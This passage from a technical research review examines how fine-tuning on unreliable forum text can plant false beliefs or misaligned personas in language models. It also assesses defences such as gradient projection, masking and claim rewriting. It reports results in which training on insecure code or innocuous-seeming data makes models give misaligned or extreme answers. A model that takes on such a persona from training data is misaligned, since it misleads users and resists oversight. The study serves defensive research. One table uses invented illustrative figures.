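Stopping training early is the simplest response, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues provide some evidence for it. The table compares GRASP on insecure code with projection against their labelled direction. Its misalignment figures include incoherent answers.

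| Training | Passes over the data | Vulnerable programs | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2 | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Projection, labelled direction | 1 | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Projection, labelled direction | 2 | 93.6% | 9.8% |
| GRASP | 2 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| GRASP | 3 | 92.3% | 0.0% |

With the labelled direction, stopping after one pass would have kept about 72% of ordinary training's improvement on the task and nearly all of the protection. After the second pass, misalignment had risen to 9.8%. The researchers attribute this to the model finding new directions to encode the malicious persona, as Goodfire predicts, but they didn't look for those directions, and the model had also learned much more of the task by then. Even after two passes, it gave only a sixth as many misaligned answers as the ordinarily trained model at almost the same level of task performance, so the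 projection did more than delay the problem, at least over that period.

With GRASP, misalignment didn't return in three passes through the data. But the model saw only 18,000 examples, counting repeats, and it could learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious on other subjects. Goodfire's prediction applies when the model can't fit the data without learning the unwanted lesson. A rumour is much closer to that case, because the false claim is part of the text that the model has to predict.

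This is also why changing what a model learns from unreliable text may last longer than blocking the learning. Epistemic Goggles gave models another way to account for the text, and the models kept rejecting a false claim for as long as the method was in use. Projection doesn't provide an alternative, so the model has to arrive at one through training.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

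The most useful experiment would train one model with projection and one without, and plot each model's accuracy on stored facts against its loss on the unreliable text at many points in a long run. At the same loss, the model trained with projection will be more accurate if the protection is real, and equally accurate if projection only delays the damage. Plotting accuracy against the number of training steps would be misleading, because any method that slows learning looks protective for a while.

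The loss curve should exclude the words that state false claims, and a second curve should cover only those words. The accuracy tests should cover the trusted questions, new wordings of them, and indirect tasks such as the game about capitals. The run should continue well past the point where ordinary training stops improving, because models can suddenly switch to a false answer.

Experiments should compare projection against a fixed reference, a regularly recomputed reference, and the same number of random directions, and should also include a run with a KL penalty on the same trusted facts. If accuracy on the trusted questions falls and recomputing the reference prevents this, the original reference had gone out of date. If accuracy on those questions holds steady but the model fails on new wordings, the trusted set is too narrow. If even a broad, regularly recomputed reference gave the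 same curve as ordinary training, Goodfire would be right about forum rumours.

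## Whether factual content can be separated from style

Projection would be useless to the developer if it blocked the forum's slang along with its rumours, even if it protected the model's facts throughout training. It can block the rumours and still let the model learn the slang only if the weight changes involved in learning a style differ from those involved in learning a claim.

### What separation would require

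An update that separates the two changes how the model writes and leaves unchanged what it asserts. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, offer a definition that makes this precise. They describe an author by two distributions, one over the contents the author tends to write about and one over the wordings the author chooses for a given content. The second is the author's style. If a model answers question $q$ with text $t$, and $t$ makes the single claim $c$, the same split gives

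$$p(t\mid q)=p(c\mid q)\;p(t\mid c,q).$$

Separation would change the style of the model's answers to every question and leave their factual content alone. For example, the model would still answer that unused muscle shrinks, but in the style of a forum post.

Taking logarithms and differentiating turns the product into a sum. Training on $t$ moves the weights along $a+b$, where $a=\nabla\log p(c\mid q)$ makes the claim more likely and $b=\nabla\log p(t\mid c,q)$ makes the wording more likely given the claim. Projecting out $a$ removes the claim's part and leaves some of $b$ unless the two gradients are parallel. For one question, the model can therefore usually learn some of the style from a small step without changing the claim's probability. But a developer cares about thousands of questions, and each one adds a direction to the protected subspace. The model can learn the style only through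 the part of $b$ orthogonal to all these directions.

### Where the line is unclear

People often disagree about which texts make the same claim, but the calculation assumes that they agree. Many readers would call the "may" in "muscle may turn into fat" a matter of tone, but removing it makes the claim stronger. A model that picks up the forum's blunt style might drop "may" from statements that need it, such as those about whether a supplement works. Loaded terms raise the same problem, since a poster who calls seed oils "poison" is using the forum's vocabulary and making a claim about health.

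Using slang requires knowing facts about language, such as the meaning of "natty". Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, count this kind of knowledge as factual content, including the knowledge that a haiku has three lines, which a model needs in order to write one. Writing a training log likewise requires knowing its format.

Typical topics are even harder to classify, because a model can mislead by what it mentions. Wang and colleagues treat an author's favourite subjects as content, but a model that brings up supplements whenever someone asks about recovery may never say anything false.

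In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) conclude that the right definition of style depends on the application. Most researchers who study style count sentiment as part of it, but turning a positive review into a negative one changes what the review says. Wibisono and Wang therefore let the user decide what must stay fixed. They call that content and everything else style. For protecting facts, a sensible rule is to count as content anything that would change a fact-checker's verdict. Under this rule, hedging and "poison" are content, but the choice of topics is style, so a developer who worries about selective emphasis has to test for it separately.

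### How fast a model learns style and facts

Early evidence suggested that models learn style more easily than facts. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in several ways, each changing only the topic, only the style or only the facts. For example, one version restated the medical facts in casual language, and another put false facts into the same academic prose. The difference in loss between an abstract and its rewrite measures how much more probability the model assigns to one than to the other.

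The preference for biomedical topics and academic style grew quickly. After 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, the models had learned most of the preference that appears in the first few words of a document. The preference for true facts over false ones grew slowly and explained only a small part of the total fall in loss. Style also needed far less capacity than facts. LoRA with well under 0.1% as many trainable parameters as the model contains taught topic and style about as well as training every weight, but it limited factual learning in the longer runs.

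This is encouraging for projection. If a style needs only a few directions, the model may be able to learn it in the space the protected facts leave free. LoRA at a very low rank might also learn the slang with little room left for facts, but it probably wouldn't keep out a rumour that hundreds of posts repeat, because such a rumour is much simpler than biomedicine.

Zhang and Wu simplified their analysis by assuming that facts and style are independent once the topic is fixed. This is close to assuming that the two can be separated, which is what the forum's developer needs to find out. Later work gives several reasons to doubt the assumption.

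### Removing content while the model learns a style

EDITORS is the most direct attempt to teach a model a style without the subject matter that comes with it. A language model first rewrites each training passage as plain statements, which keep the people, events and claims but drop the author's manner. The program trains a LoRA adapter on these statements and takes the $k$ leading input patterns (right singular vectors) of its weight change, collected in a matrix $V$. The program then discards the content adapter and trains a new adapter on the original passages, replacing the input $x$ of each adapted attention matrix with

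$$x'=x-VV^{\top}x .$$

Neither the frozen weights nor the new adapter receives the content directions at these matrices. CAFT also removes directions from activations during training, but EDITORS keeps the removal in place when people use the finished model.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the work of 30 literary authors and prompted it to write about a given subject in a given author's style. They used six classifiers to test whether the output matched the author's style and two language models to assess whether it kept to the subject. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the author's training texts, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a high value is a sign of memorisation.

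| Method | Recognised as the author | Kept to the subject | Overlap with training texts (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8% | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the author | 44.3% | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS, starting from an ordinary adapter | 54.1% | 39.2 | 45.6 |
| EDITORS | 55.1% | 68.2 | 27.4 |

EDITORS imitated the authors better than ordinary fine-tuning did while copying much less. When the model wrote without a set subject, its advantage in style was small (56.5% against 53.4%), but its BLEU score was again lower (27.1 against 40.4). Increasing the number of content directions removed, $k$, from 4 to 16 raised the score for keeping to the subject from 54.7 to 69.5 and lowered BLEU from 29.4 to 25.1, with little change in style.

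Removing the content directions after ordinary training on the passages had little effect on what the adapter had memorised (third row of the table). A developer would need to apply the protection from the first training step.

On blog posts, which resemble forum posts more than novels do, recognition rose from 22.1% to 37.6%, but BLEU fell only from 36.6 to 35.0. So the improvement in style carried over to informal writing, but most of the reduction in copying did not.

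Wang and colleagues also tested whether their content directions carry content. They generated a factual question about each passage and put the questions to several versions of the model. In all four base models they tried, the content adapter answered best. This is limited evidence, because an adapter trained on plain statements of the facts ought to answer questions about them, and it doesn't show that the leading 8 or 16 directions hold most of those facts. The style adapter did worse than an adapter trained in the ordinary way, which supports the method, though Wang and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

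A classifier could still name the author from the plain statements 52.8% of the time for news, 33.7% for blogs and 27.2% for literature, compared with 80 to 84% from the original texts and 2 to 3% by guessing. Some of this accuracy must come from what the authors write about, and some may come from leftover style. If the statements do retain some style, directions computed from them will remove some of the style too.

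### Why constraining the weights did worse

The comparison most relevant to gradient projection applied the same content directions to the weights instead. After every optimiser step, the program removed the components of the LoRA matrix $A$ along $V$, so that the finished update satisfied $\Delta W V=0$, the null-space condition that Gradient Projection Memory uses. Another version trained an adapter normally and projected it once at the end.

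Wang and colleagues tested both versions on recognising authors rather than imitating them. EDITORS beat both on all three datasets. The constraint during training improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than EDITORS did, and the projection at the end did much worse than EDITORS, especially on blogs. They explain that content still passes through the frozen weights when only the update is constrained, so the model can still tell authors apart by their subjects.

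That is a defect in a classifier that should rely on style. For a developer who wants to keep a model's facts, it is closer to a benefit, because the frozen weights contain the model's knowledge of physiology. Permanently removing content directions from the activations may make that knowledge harder to use. The comparison therefore shows that constraining the weights is a poor way to make a model ignore content, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so can stop a model from learning false content. Testing that would require asking the finished models about facts they had learned in pretraining.

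### Separating style from truth in a finished model

Researchers can directly measure whether changing a trained model's style alters what it asserts. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *StyliTruth* by steering a model's activations as it wrote. In one of their examples, a model steered towards Shakespearean English and asked which birds can add as well as humans replied, in roughly that style, that parrots, magpies and canaries have some skill at addition.

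Shen and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each head, they compared the average change in activations from ordinary to stylised answers with the average change from false to true ones. The two changes were nearly perpendicular in most heads, but overlapped significantly more in heads that responded strongly to both style and truth. The overlap is therefore limited to part of the model, which is evidence that factual content can be partly separated from style.

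StyliTruth steers along several directions for style and several for truth. In the attention heads that respond to both, it first projects the truth directions away from the style directions so that the two adjustments don't interfere. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writing in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel. The style score multiplies measures of style strength, preserved meaning and fluency. The last column gives the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

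| Steering | Style score | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 68% |
| Style and truth, without separation | 0.110 | 32% |
| Style and truth, with separation | 0.155 | 50% |

Separating the directions improved both scores and recovered half of the lost accuracy. Adopting the new style still lowered the model's truthfulness by 18 points, even though part of the method pushed it towards true answers. In Shakespearean English, 39% of its answers were true and informative, compared with 33% for the best competing method.

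Shen and colleagues argue that removing the style directions loses almost none of the information about truth. They assume the two sets of directions are unrelated and estimate the loss as $K/d$, where $K$ is the number of style directions and $d$ the number of dimensions. But each head in this model has 128 dimensions, and the best results used $K=64$, so the formula gives a loss of one half. The assumption is also least plausible in the heads where they apply it, because they selected those heads for the overlap between style and truth.

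Steering is cruder than training because it pushes every answer in a fixed set of directions, whereas gradient descent may find a way to produce the style with less loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that a style can reduce accuracy without any false text, but fine-tuning may cause a larger or smaller loss.

### What style classifiers and representations pick up

A developer also needs to measure style, and possibly to compute a direction for it. Both are difficult when a community writes about its own subjects. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured the problem with English translations of the Bible, where the same passage exists in several styles. They defined the overlap between styles as

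$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about a text's style and $I(C;S)$ is how much of it disappears once the passage is known. At $\alpha=0$ every passage appears in only one style, so a classifier can succeed by recognising passages. At $\alpha=1$ every passage appears in all of them and only the style can help.

A classifier trained on two translations at $\alpha=0$ scored 94.9% on new data of the same kind. When the test passages appeared in both translations, it scored 55.3%, hardly better than guessing. It had learned mostly content, which the first test could not reveal. A classifier trained at $\alpha=1$ scored 86 to 89% whatever the overlap in the test data. Its internal representation also lost most of the information about which passage it was reading. Liu and colleagues could use that representation to match passages across translations less than 10%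 of the time, compared with over 70% for the classifier trained at $\alpha=0$.

So a classifier can learn style with little content if the two are not correlated in its training data. Comparing a weightlifting forum with an encyclopedia is close to $\alpha=0$, so a direction computed from that comparison would mix the slang with the subject, and probably with the rumours too. Partial overlap helps only partly, since training at $\alpha=0.4$ gave 75.5% on fully shared content.

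Style representations designed to ignore content can also encode it. Wibisono and Wang applied two published style representations to simple sentences that praised or criticised a food or drink. A classifier using only these representations could tell whether a sentence was about food or drink, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the same two representations as an independent check on EDITORS, so that check may partly have measured content.

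Wibisono and Wang then trained their own pair of representations, one for content and one for style. This worked on the food and drink sentences, where the style representation predicted the subject at 0.52, about chance. It worked poorly on 20,000 news headlines, where the style representation mostly captured sentence structure, because the language model that generated the training pairs had kept that structure fixed and changed little else. A style representation learns whatever its "same style" examples have in common, so the examples for a forum would need to share slang, tone and format.

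They also point out that content and style can be separated only if any content can occur in any style. If all the positive reviews were about food and all the negative ones about drink, no method could separate sentiment from subject. The claim that muscle turns into fat may be nearly as hard to separate from the forum's style if few people make it in any other style.

The internal signs of truth also vary with style. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated simple, plainly worded statements almost perfectly. They did steadily worse as typos, "Yoda speak" and translation made the wording less familiar, even for questions the model answered correctly in a standard test. A developer who probed a model with forum-style sentences might therefore conclude that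 it had lost a fact when only the wording had changed.

### Accurate text that changes other answers

Protecting facts against false claims assumes that the false claims do the damage. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found large changes in a model's views after training on text that a fact-checker would mostly pass. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. The model's views moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, which they call ideological generalisation. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within a point of the original, so the training had not simply damaged the model.

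Graham and colleagues found that training on non-political text could also make a model's political responses more extreme. They trained a model on 100 conversations about music that favoured country over pop and hip-hop. On prompts that probed for hard-right views, it scored 0.65 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model and 0.28 for the one trained on right-leaning economics. Training also changed some factual claims. A version trained on right-leaning economics in a chatty assistant's tone asserted that genes explain most of the gap between Black and white IQ scores, a claim the original model dismissed.

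The food-safety data comes closest to isolating style. It includes accurate answers to 100 questions and versions of those answers rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, with the same content. Before fine-tuning, the model's tendency to push back when users expressed dangerous delusions was 0.74. Training on the rewritten answers lowered it to 0.58, and training on pseudoscientific answers lowered it to 0.10. False content therefore did far more harm than a misleading tone, though the tone also did some. Because both drops are measured from the model before fine-tuning, part of the drop to 0.58 may come from fine-tuning on food safety in any voice.

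Selective emphasis had about the same effect as tone. In another dataset, every claim about a dietary supplement had research behind it, but the answers promoted the product and ended with an invitation to buy. Pushback fell to 0.59.

Other studies also suggest that style and factual content are hard to separate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for rewriting the training data asked for more warmth without changing any factual detail, but the resulting models were less reliable and more sycophantic. Training a model to use particular words can also change its beliefs. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4.1, trained to answer with archaic bird names, took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, so it may depend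 on a model's size or how it was built.

The persona account behind GRASP would explain these results if a model treats style as evidence about who is speaking. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found that probes detected truth better in small models whose training data included a truthful persona, a kind of speaker who tends to be right. Wellness prose and bad health advice occur together in human writing, so a model that links them has learned a real pattern in that writing.

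The trusted set used for projection therefore has to cover more than the forum's subject. Trusted facts about muscle would not stop a model from inferring that people who write like the forum's members distrust vaccines. A method that blocks a shared pattern may do better, since GRASP more than halved a similar political shift after training on financial advice.

### Separating facts from style in the text

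A developer can mask factual words, leaving them out of the loss, instead of separating facts from style in the gradient. The model still reads "when you stop lifting, muscle turns into fat", but it is not trained to predict "fat". Masking removes the whole gradient at that position, whereas projection removes only the part that overlaps with a trusted fact. A developer who wants only the style could mask every factual claim, which would require a tool that detects claims but not one that judges whether they are true.

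Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, combine masking with a second measure. A program extracts the individual factual claims from each training answer, marks the words that state them and gives each sentence a risk score. A sentence that depends on an earlier risky one inherits its risk. On risky factual words, PRISM adds a penalty proportional to

$$-\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the word in the text. The penalty grows with the model's confidence, and it moves probability to whatever alternatives the model already considers plausible. It applies only where the model already prefers the word and would go on preferring it after the adjustment, so it makes the model less sure without dictating another answer.

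The gains were modest. Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, using three factual tests and four general ones.

| Model | Factual average, ordinary | Factual average, PRISM | General average, ordinary | General average, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.0 |

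In the 4-billion-parameter model, masking without the penalty scored 73.8 on the factual tests and 75.0 on the general ones, slightly below ordinary training on both. These scores are weak evidence against masking because the training answers came from a strong model and were presumably mostly correct, so there was little false content to mask. Two of the three factual tests also supplied relevant passages with each question, so they measured how well the models used evidence more than what they had stored.

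Masked words remain in the model's context, so the model still learns to predict unmasked text that follows from them. These results can't show this weakness. If a post says muscle turns into fat and then adds "so never take a month off", masking the claim doesn't stop the model from learning the advice. Marking inherited risk is meant to catch such sentences, but on a forum the consequences of a belief may appear throughout the thread.

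The other option is to rewrite the training text. Becker and colleagues developed Recall Rewrite, which keeps only claims that the model has already learned. For each claim in a training answer, a second model writes five questions, and the model to be trained answers each one twice. The claim counts as learned if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the claims that fail this test, preserving its structure and style.

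Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 conversations and trained Qwen3 4B on the result. They checked the claims the model made when describing 500 varied subjects and writing 500 short biographies.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, varied subjects | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims, varied subjects | 8,059 | 6,157 |
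| Number of supported claims, biographies | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals, varied subjects | 2 | 55 |
| Refusals, biographies | 4 | 252 |

The model became more accurate partly because it made fewer statements. It refused to write half of the biographies and made only about half as many correct statements in total as the ordinary model. The refusals mostly concerned people about whom the ordinary model had fabricated information, so refusing was often appropriate.

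A further experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the numbers of examples and refusals constant. The share of the model's statements on varied subjects that were supported was 84.7% when all the claims were known, 78.7% when half were, and 79.0% when none were. Using half known claims therefore gave no measurable benefit over using none, which suggests that partially rewriting a forum might be a waste of effort.

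Recall Rewrite needs no list of true or false statements because it removes claims that the model's existing knowledge doesn't support. For example, a model that has learned that unused muscle shrinks would remove a post's claim that muscle turns into fat. But it would also remove the definition of any slang term it hadn't learned, which is what the developer wanted to teach it, so the developer would have to exempt statements about the meanings of words. The rewriting model might also smooth out the forum's voice, which the factuality tests don't measure.

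Both approaches require going through the training text, and the main convenience of projection is that it avoids this. Recall Rewrite calls a second model several times for every claim, and Becker and colleagues consider it too expensive for large datasets in its present form.

### An experiment that crosses claims with styles

These studies vary style or truth, but forum text can differ from reliable text in both, and none of the studies tests projection on the combination. In a decisive experiment, researchers would write true and false versions of several hundred facts, each in both plain prose and forum style, to make four training sets, one for each combination of truth and style. They would then train the same starting model on each set with and without projection against trusted facts, making eight kinds of run.

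After each run, the experimenters would ask the model about every fact and record how it divides its probability among the same four kinds of answer. The table gives invented figures for a model trained on false claims written in the style of forum posts.

| Possible result | True, plain | True, forum | False, plain | False, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Learns the style and the claims | 2% | 18% | 8% | 72% |
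| Learns only the style | 9% | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| Learns only the claims | 18% | 2% | 72% | 8% |
| Makes the claims only in forum style | 9% | 18% | 1% | 72% |

Separation means learning only the style. The model then uses forum style 90% of the time, up from 10%, and within each style it still gives the true answer nine times out of ten. The last row shows why all four columns are necessary. In a plain-prose quiz, that model's facts would appear intact, but it asserts the rumour in most of its forum-style answers. A developer might accept this if the model is meant to imitate posters, but not if it is meant to advise them.

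The other training sets show where a failure comes from. If true claims in forum style lower the model's accuracy, the style itself is doing harm, as the wellness voice seems to. Let $D$ be the change in the average margin between true and false answers after training on a given set. The quantity

$$\big(D_{\text{false, forum}}-D_{\text{true, forum}}\big)-\big(D_{\text{false, plain}}-D_{\text{true, plain}}\big)$$

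is zero if the model takes up false claims equally readily in both styles. A negative value would mean that forum style makes them more persuasive. If projection brings both $D_{\text{false, forum}}$ and $D_{\text{true, forum}}$ close to zero while the model still learns to write like the forum, the developer has what they need.

Much of the material already exists or can be generated. When Zhang and Wu instructed ChatGPT to change a single factor, human judges found that it did so about 95% of the time, and newer models should do better. Graham and colleagues' food-safety data has accurate answers in two voices and false answers in one, and lacks only false answers in a scientist's voice.

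The trusted set should cover only half of the facts. It should come in two versions, one entirely in plain prose and one in both styles, because a reference computed from plain sentences may not protect the same facts in slang. To measure style, researchers should ask the models to write about subjects absent from all the training sets and score the results with a classifier trained on fully shared content. A separate test should check whether the models use words such as "natty" correctly.

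Finally, the researchers should vary the number of protected directions and plot each model's accuracy against how well it has learned the style. If accuracy improves only as the models learn less of the style, facts and style share too many directions for projection to separate them, and the developer would do better to edit the text.

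## Whether projection can tell a falsehood from a correction

Even if projection lasted through training and left the forum's style alone, it would still protect what the model has already stored, whether or not that is true. A forum can sometimes correct the model's errors. For example, its posters may report a new deadlift record within hours, while the model still gives the old one.

Projection can't distinguish a correction from a rumour, because a gradient depends only on the text and the current weights. If the model chooses between a stored answer and a new one, a post that asserts the new answer pushes the weights along the gradient of the margin between them. Projecting that gradient out of the update removes the push completely, whichever answer is true.

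### Four kinds of claim

| Claim in a forum post | Example | What the developer wants | What projection probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | Muscle turns into fat | Block it | Blocks it if the reference covers the fact |
| Lie about something unknown | A new powder contains caffeine, when it has none | Block it | Lets the model learn it |
| True new fact | A new powder contains caffeine, and it does | Let the model learn it | Lets the model learn it |
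| True correction | Someone has broken the deadlift record | Let the model learn it | Blocks it if the reference covers the old record |

Projection is designed for lies about known facts, where the post's gradient opposes the gradient of a fact the developer has protected. The model has no stored answer about the powder to protect. The sentence "this powder contains caffeine" also produces the same gradient whether or not it is true, so projection has to treat the lie and the true new fact alike. For the same reason, it treats the new record like the rumour about muscle. In effect, projection sorts claims by whether they conflict with protected facts, although the developer wants to sort them by truth.

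How much projection interferes with corrections depends on the reference. If the trusted set still lists the old record, both always-on and conflict-only projection block the new one. If the trusted set is right and the model is wrong, a post with the right answer lowers the trusted loss. Conflict-only projection lets that update through, but always-on projection removes it, so the model keeps its error. If the reference measures drift from the original model's predictions, projection also protects the model's mistakes. If the trusted set doesn't mention the subject, projection blocks the correction only where the gradients happen to overlap.

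### An experiment with lies, new facts and updates

In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested all four kinds of claim. They didn't use projection, but one of their checks also relies on conflict with what a model has stored. They studied models that keep learning from their users. Some methods for training such models choose text by surprise, the negative log-probability the model gives the text, because a surprising text is probably new.

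The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They trained each model on a stream of short claims, including 400 true facts about invented people, such as their professions and the instruments they played. In the main setting, the stream also contained 171 lies, about half of them about the invented people and half about real facts that the model had previously ranked correctly. Later runs added 100 legitimate updates, which were real facts that the researchers altered and declared to be the new truth.

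The researchers could switch five checks on or off:

- **Surprise:** train only on claims that the current model finds unlikely.
- **Prior conflict:** hold back claims that the original model finds much less likely than its own answer.
- **Judge:** train only on claims that a verifier approves.
- **Evidence route:** accept a claim held back for prior conflict if a trusted source states the same thing.
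- **Regression test:** undo a round of training if the model gets worse on 200 unrelated facts.

The prior conflict check computes

$$\text{gap}(c)=s(c)-s(\hat y),$$

where $s$ is the average surprise per token under the original model, $c$ is the claim and $\hat y$ is the model's own answer. It holds back claims with a gap of at least 6, which means that their probability per token is about 400 times lower than that of the model's answer.

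With surprise as the only check, the smallest model absorbed 99 to 100% of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86% of those about invented people. On known facts, the check did worse than random selection. The model absorbed 99.5% of the lies with the surprise check and 88.9% when it trained on the same number of randomly chosen claims in the same runs. A lie about a known fact is always surprising, so the surprise check never filters it out.

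Metales and Grabenheinrich used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the gap separates different kinds of claim. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen true claim. At 1, every lie has a larger gap than every true claim, and 0.5 is chance. For lies about known facts against true new facts, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.83 across the three models. The AUC doesn't give error rates, which also depend on the threshold. In the smallest model, a threshold of 6 held back 76% of those lies but also 27% of the true new facts. For lies about invented people, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.50.

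The score for separating lies about known facts from legitimate updates was 0.53, and the check held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. The design made this result almost inevitable, because the lies and the updates were the same kind of altered fact with different labels. Real updates may be easier to recognise. A new champion, for example, is often someone the model already associates with the sport, so the update might conflict less with what the model has learned. The experiment shows that conflict alone can't identify a correction, but 0.53 is probably a pessimistic estimate for real news.

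The gap may mostly detect that a claim concerns a subject the model knows, and may measure little about the claim itself. The original model's confidence in its own answer, which does not depend on the claim, separated lies about known facts from true new facts about equally well (0.80 to 0.88).

The table shows the smallest model's results with trusted sources for half of the claims and a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time.

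| Checks in use | Lies about known facts believed | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 100% | 99% | 77% | 257 |
| Surprise and judge | 18% | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Surprise, judge and prior conflict | 7% | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| The same, with the evidence route | 9% | 62% | 72% | 24 |

Adding the prior conflict check more than halved the number of lies the model learned, but the model then missed about three quarters of the legitimate updates. The check holds back whole claims and applies to all of the model's knowledge. Projection against trusted facts would probably block fewer corrections, and fewer lies, because it removes only part of a gradient and covers only part of that knowledge.

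### Whether protection extends beyond the trusted set

The regression test failed for a reason that matters for projection. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, the test undid about 38 rounds of training per run, but lies made up 14.7% of the claims the model trained on, compared with 15.3% without the test. The test also reduced the share of new facts learned from 67% to 40%. Metales and Grabenheinrich conclude that testing unrelated facts doesn't reveal a lie, because a lie about one fact barely affects the model's answers about the others.

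If training on a lie leaves the trusted facts almost unchanged, the lie's gradient must barely overlap with theirs, so projection has almost nothing to remove. A reference built from a sample of facts may therefore not protect facts outside the sample. This is an inference from work that didn't test projection.

The training procedure provides some further support. It included a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on 300 known facts close to the original ones, but the surprise-driven learner still absorbed nearly every lie about known facts. The facts targeted by those lies were presumably not among the 300.

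There is also evidence that training on contradictions can damage a model's recall of unrelated facts. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-2 and GPT-J models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more. In the smallest model, accuracy on the original facts stayed at about 93%. They then trained the models on claims that contradicted the newer facts. Accuracy on the 2,000 original, unrelated facts fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictory claims. With full fine-tuning, the contradictions took twice as many passes to learn, which could explain some of the damage, but LoRA runs of equal length showed the same pattern.

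These were older models, and the facts they lost were ones they had only just learned. Metales and Grabenheinrich also replayed earlier claims and used the KL penalty, which probably limited the damage, but their models still lost about 5 percentage points on untouched facts after learning most of the updates. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also found that training on one false fact partly affected others. It measured how strongly a model's activations mark a statement as false. In the original model, this score averaged 0.534 for false facts. After the training, it was 0.006 for the trained fact and 0.324 for other false facts, about 40% below the original average.

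Low overlap between updates doesn't guarantee that earlier facts survive. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model was taught 20 invented facts one after another. A penalty that made successive LoRA updates more orthogonal reduced their overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit from three runs. Even without the penalty, the updates hardly overlapped, yet the model got more than half of these questions wrong.

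Protecting more facts leaves less room for learning, so a method that protects as many as AlphaEdit does has to let small errors through. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found in *BetaEdit* that these errors accumulated over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, until the layer's outputs on the protected facts had often changed more than under MEMIT, which uses no projection.

Researchers could test the inference directly by adding projection to Metales and Grabenheinrich's stream. They would compare lies about trusted facts with lies about increasingly distant ones, from a rewording or the same subject to an unrelated topic. Before training, they would measure the overlap between each lie's gradient and the reference. Once each version of the model had learned the true new facts equally well, they would compare how many lies it absorbed with projection, without it, and with random directions. If projection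 protects only the trusted facts and their rewordings, the inference is correct. If protection fades gradually with distance, the results would show how many facts a developer needs per subject.

### Judging claims before the update

Another view is that a judge or trusted source should decide before the update which claims the model may learn, so the gradient needs no constraint. Surprise can't serve as the filter, because new and corrupted passages in *Autolearn* (2026) differed in average surprise by only 0.12 standard deviations. Training can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods either, since Krestnikov's models did not favor the truth over most consistent false rules.

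A judge can decide whether a claim is a falsehood or a correction, but the model then learns the judge's mistakes. With simulated judges, Metales and Grabenheinrich's model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others. Real judges made different mistakes. The table shows how often two language models, acting as judges, accepted each kind of claim.

| Claim | phi4 (14 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
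|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True new fact with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True new fact without a source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update without a source | 4% | 1% |

The instructions said that any source provided was correct, but both judges still rejected most of the sourced updates. They favoured their stored facts much as projection would, so screening updates with a judge can reproduce the same problem. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved only about 1% of the lies but also rejected almost every true claim that had no source. Forum posts rarely cite sources, so a judge this strict might reject the meaning of a new slang term along with the rumours.

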